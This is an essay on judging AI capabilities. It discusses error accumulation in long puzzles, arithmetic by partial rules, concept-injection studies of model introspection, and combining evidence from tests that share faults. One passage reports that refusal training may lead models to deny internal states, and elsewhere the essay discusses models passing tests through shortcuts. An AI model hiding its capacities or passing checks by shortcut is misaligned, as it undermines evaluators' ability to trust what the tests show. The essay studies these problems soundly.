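A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets larger, even if its reasoning does not. Suppose a model understands how to solve the Tower of Hanoi equally well at every size, but gets each move right only 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the solution. It would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight, and about 3 times in 100,000 with ten.

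Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turn this idea into a more realistic formula. They propose that small errors build up as a model reads through many similar symbols, and that it makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable quantities, a rate of noise r and the number of directions in which the model is likely to go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of c steps is

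1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 31 steps, 63% at 100 and 14% at 255, so it stays high for a while and then drops quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random to prevent recall and gave the models a rule that determines every move. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly as the formula predicts. Many other explanations might produce a curve of this shape, so the fit does not prove that noise is the cause. But because the models were given the rule, their failures do not show that they were unable to devise a solution.

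If a model fails because of slips, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A language model chose each move in a separate request, and the system repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winner needs a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is at most about 1 in 100 million, so the whole solution would be free of errors about 99% of the time. This result shows that individual moves were well within the models' abilities. It doesn't show that a model could have organised the whole task, because the designers had already divided the puzzle into single moves.

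How to interpret the original failures depends on which capacity the puzzles are meant to measure. The failures are good evidence that those models, which newer ones have long surpassed, could not reliably carry out a long procedure without help, but much weaker evidence that the models could not work out the procedure.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Looking inside a model can reveal a capacity that its score doesn't reflect. Millière and Rathkopf describe small models that researchers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The models developed a general procedure for this but still got new sums wrong, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered. Their scores on new sums improved after further training removed the memorised answers.

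Examining a model's internals can also show that it gets right answers in an unexpected way. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Parts of the network respond to particular patterns in the numbers, such as one number being within a certain range, and favour answers that fit the pattern. As a simplified example, given 23 + 34, one rule might favour answers between 50 and 60, and another might favour answers that end in 7. Only 57 satisfies both rules, so together they give the right answer even though neither performs addition.

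Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to deny that a model can do arithmetic just because its method is not one people use. They think the capacity depends on whether the method is general, so a model that adds in a strange but general way can add, while one that relies on a huge table of memorised sums cannot.

A bag of partial rules falls between these two cases. It is more general than a table, because a few rules can combine to answer sums the model has never seen. But rules for numbers in certain ranges may not help with numbers outside them. An evaluator who finds partial rules therefore has good reason to test the model on longer numbers before deciding whether it has the capacity for addition in general.

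Raju and Netrapalli's formula for a model's errors worked for two models on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that Gemini was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one procedure digit by digit, its errors fitted the formula.

Researchers who study a model's inner workings can also mistake a substitute for the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a meaningful pattern found in a network can contribute little to what the network does. For example, a researcher may find a component that tracks beliefs even though the model answers questions about beliefs by other means. To check for this, researchers usually change the pattern and see whether the answers change too.

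### Putting a concept into a model's activity

Changing a model's internal activity is especially useful for testing introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts. Models train on many descriptions of people noticing what they are thinking, so a model could write such a description without having noticed anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by inserting a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model detected it. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, first published the experiments in 2025.

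A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for a word like "bread", Lindsey recorded these numbers as the model processed the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activity in another conversation pushes the model towards the idea of bread, although nobody has mentioned it. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

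A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming the concept. The last condition excludes responses in which the model learns about the injection by reading its own words. In one such response, the model said it detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then remarked that this was odd.

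Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. Its reports of an injected thought were therefore very likely correct, but its failure to report one was only weak evidence that none was there.

Lindsey ran several controls to test simpler explanations. The injection might have made the model say yes to everything, so Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The injection might also have made the model more likely to say "bread", and it might have claimed to detect a thought only because that let it use the word. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still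 detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

The explanation in the prompt mattered a good deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Another experiment came closer to spontaneous use. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was intentional.

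These results are strong evidence that some of the model's reports depend on its internal states and do not merely imitate people. They are weaker evidence of introspection in a fuller sense. Lindsey did not directly show that the model represents its own thoughts as thoughts, and suggested that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. The model also added descriptions of how the injected thought felt, which the experiment gives no reason to believe.

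Later studies have found that the result depends on the model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the control with unrelated questions in small models, asking, for example, whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. A general shift towards "yes" accounted for the entire effect in these models, so they showed no sign of introspection.

Larger open models do seem to detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. Before the later stages of its training, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. After those stages, it made no false claims and detected some of the injections. The study traces this ability to a group of components that respond to disturbances in the model's activity and suppress another group, which produces the answer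 "no" by default.

The same study shows how training can hide a capacity. Developers often train models to refuse certain requests, and this may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement from changing the prompt. A Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

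Models are worse at identifying the injected concept than at noticing that something has happened. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two large open models could detect an injection without identifying the concept, and their guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did somewhat better. Its answers provided 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Most of these findings would fit an ability to detect that something is unusual, combined with a partial ability to identify it.

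It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary conversations because, as Lindsey points out, concept injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in training or use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces noticing an injection and naming the concept to largely separate mechanisms, so explaining one does not explain the other. For now, evidence from inside a model can support or undermine a particular explanation of why the model passed a test, but it cannot replace behavioural tests.

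### Combining the evidence

An evaluator can apply Bayes' rule after each new piece of evidence, but has to allow for tests that share a fault. In the earlier example, 90% of systems with the capacity pass the test, and so do 60% of systems without it. Suppose the 60% arises because half of the systems without the capacity have learned a shortcut that always works on this test, and the other half pass by luck 20% of the time.

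The model passes this test and then a second one. The table shows the probability the evaluator should give to the model having the capacity, starting from even odds and assuming that systems with the capacity pass each test 90% of the time, independently of the other test.

| Second test | Pass both with the capacity | Pass both without it | Belief after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shortcut works | 81% | 52% | 61% |
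| The shortcut is useless, and passing takes luck | 81% | 12% | 87% |

After the first pass, belief that the system has the capacity stood at 60%. Passing a second test with the same fault raises it by only one point, because most systems that passed the first test without the capacity will also pass the second. An evaluator who treated the two results as independent would wrongly raise it to 69%. A test on which the shortcut fails provides far stronger evidence, even though it is no harder for a capable system.

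Tests can look very different and still share a fault. The horse Clever Hans was tested on both fractions and musical chords, but in both cases the questioner knew the answers. An altered version of an agent benchmark may use the same faulty grader as the original. Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a fault. For example, a cue in the wording of a question would not explain why a model's answers change correspondingly when researchers alter its internal activity.

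Even a varied set of tests may miss a substitute that nobody has thought of. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a system without the capacity has a substitute that passes every test the evaluator can devise. An evaluator who starts from even odds could then never be more than about 98% confident that a system has the capacity, however many tests it passes, even if systems with the capacity never failed.
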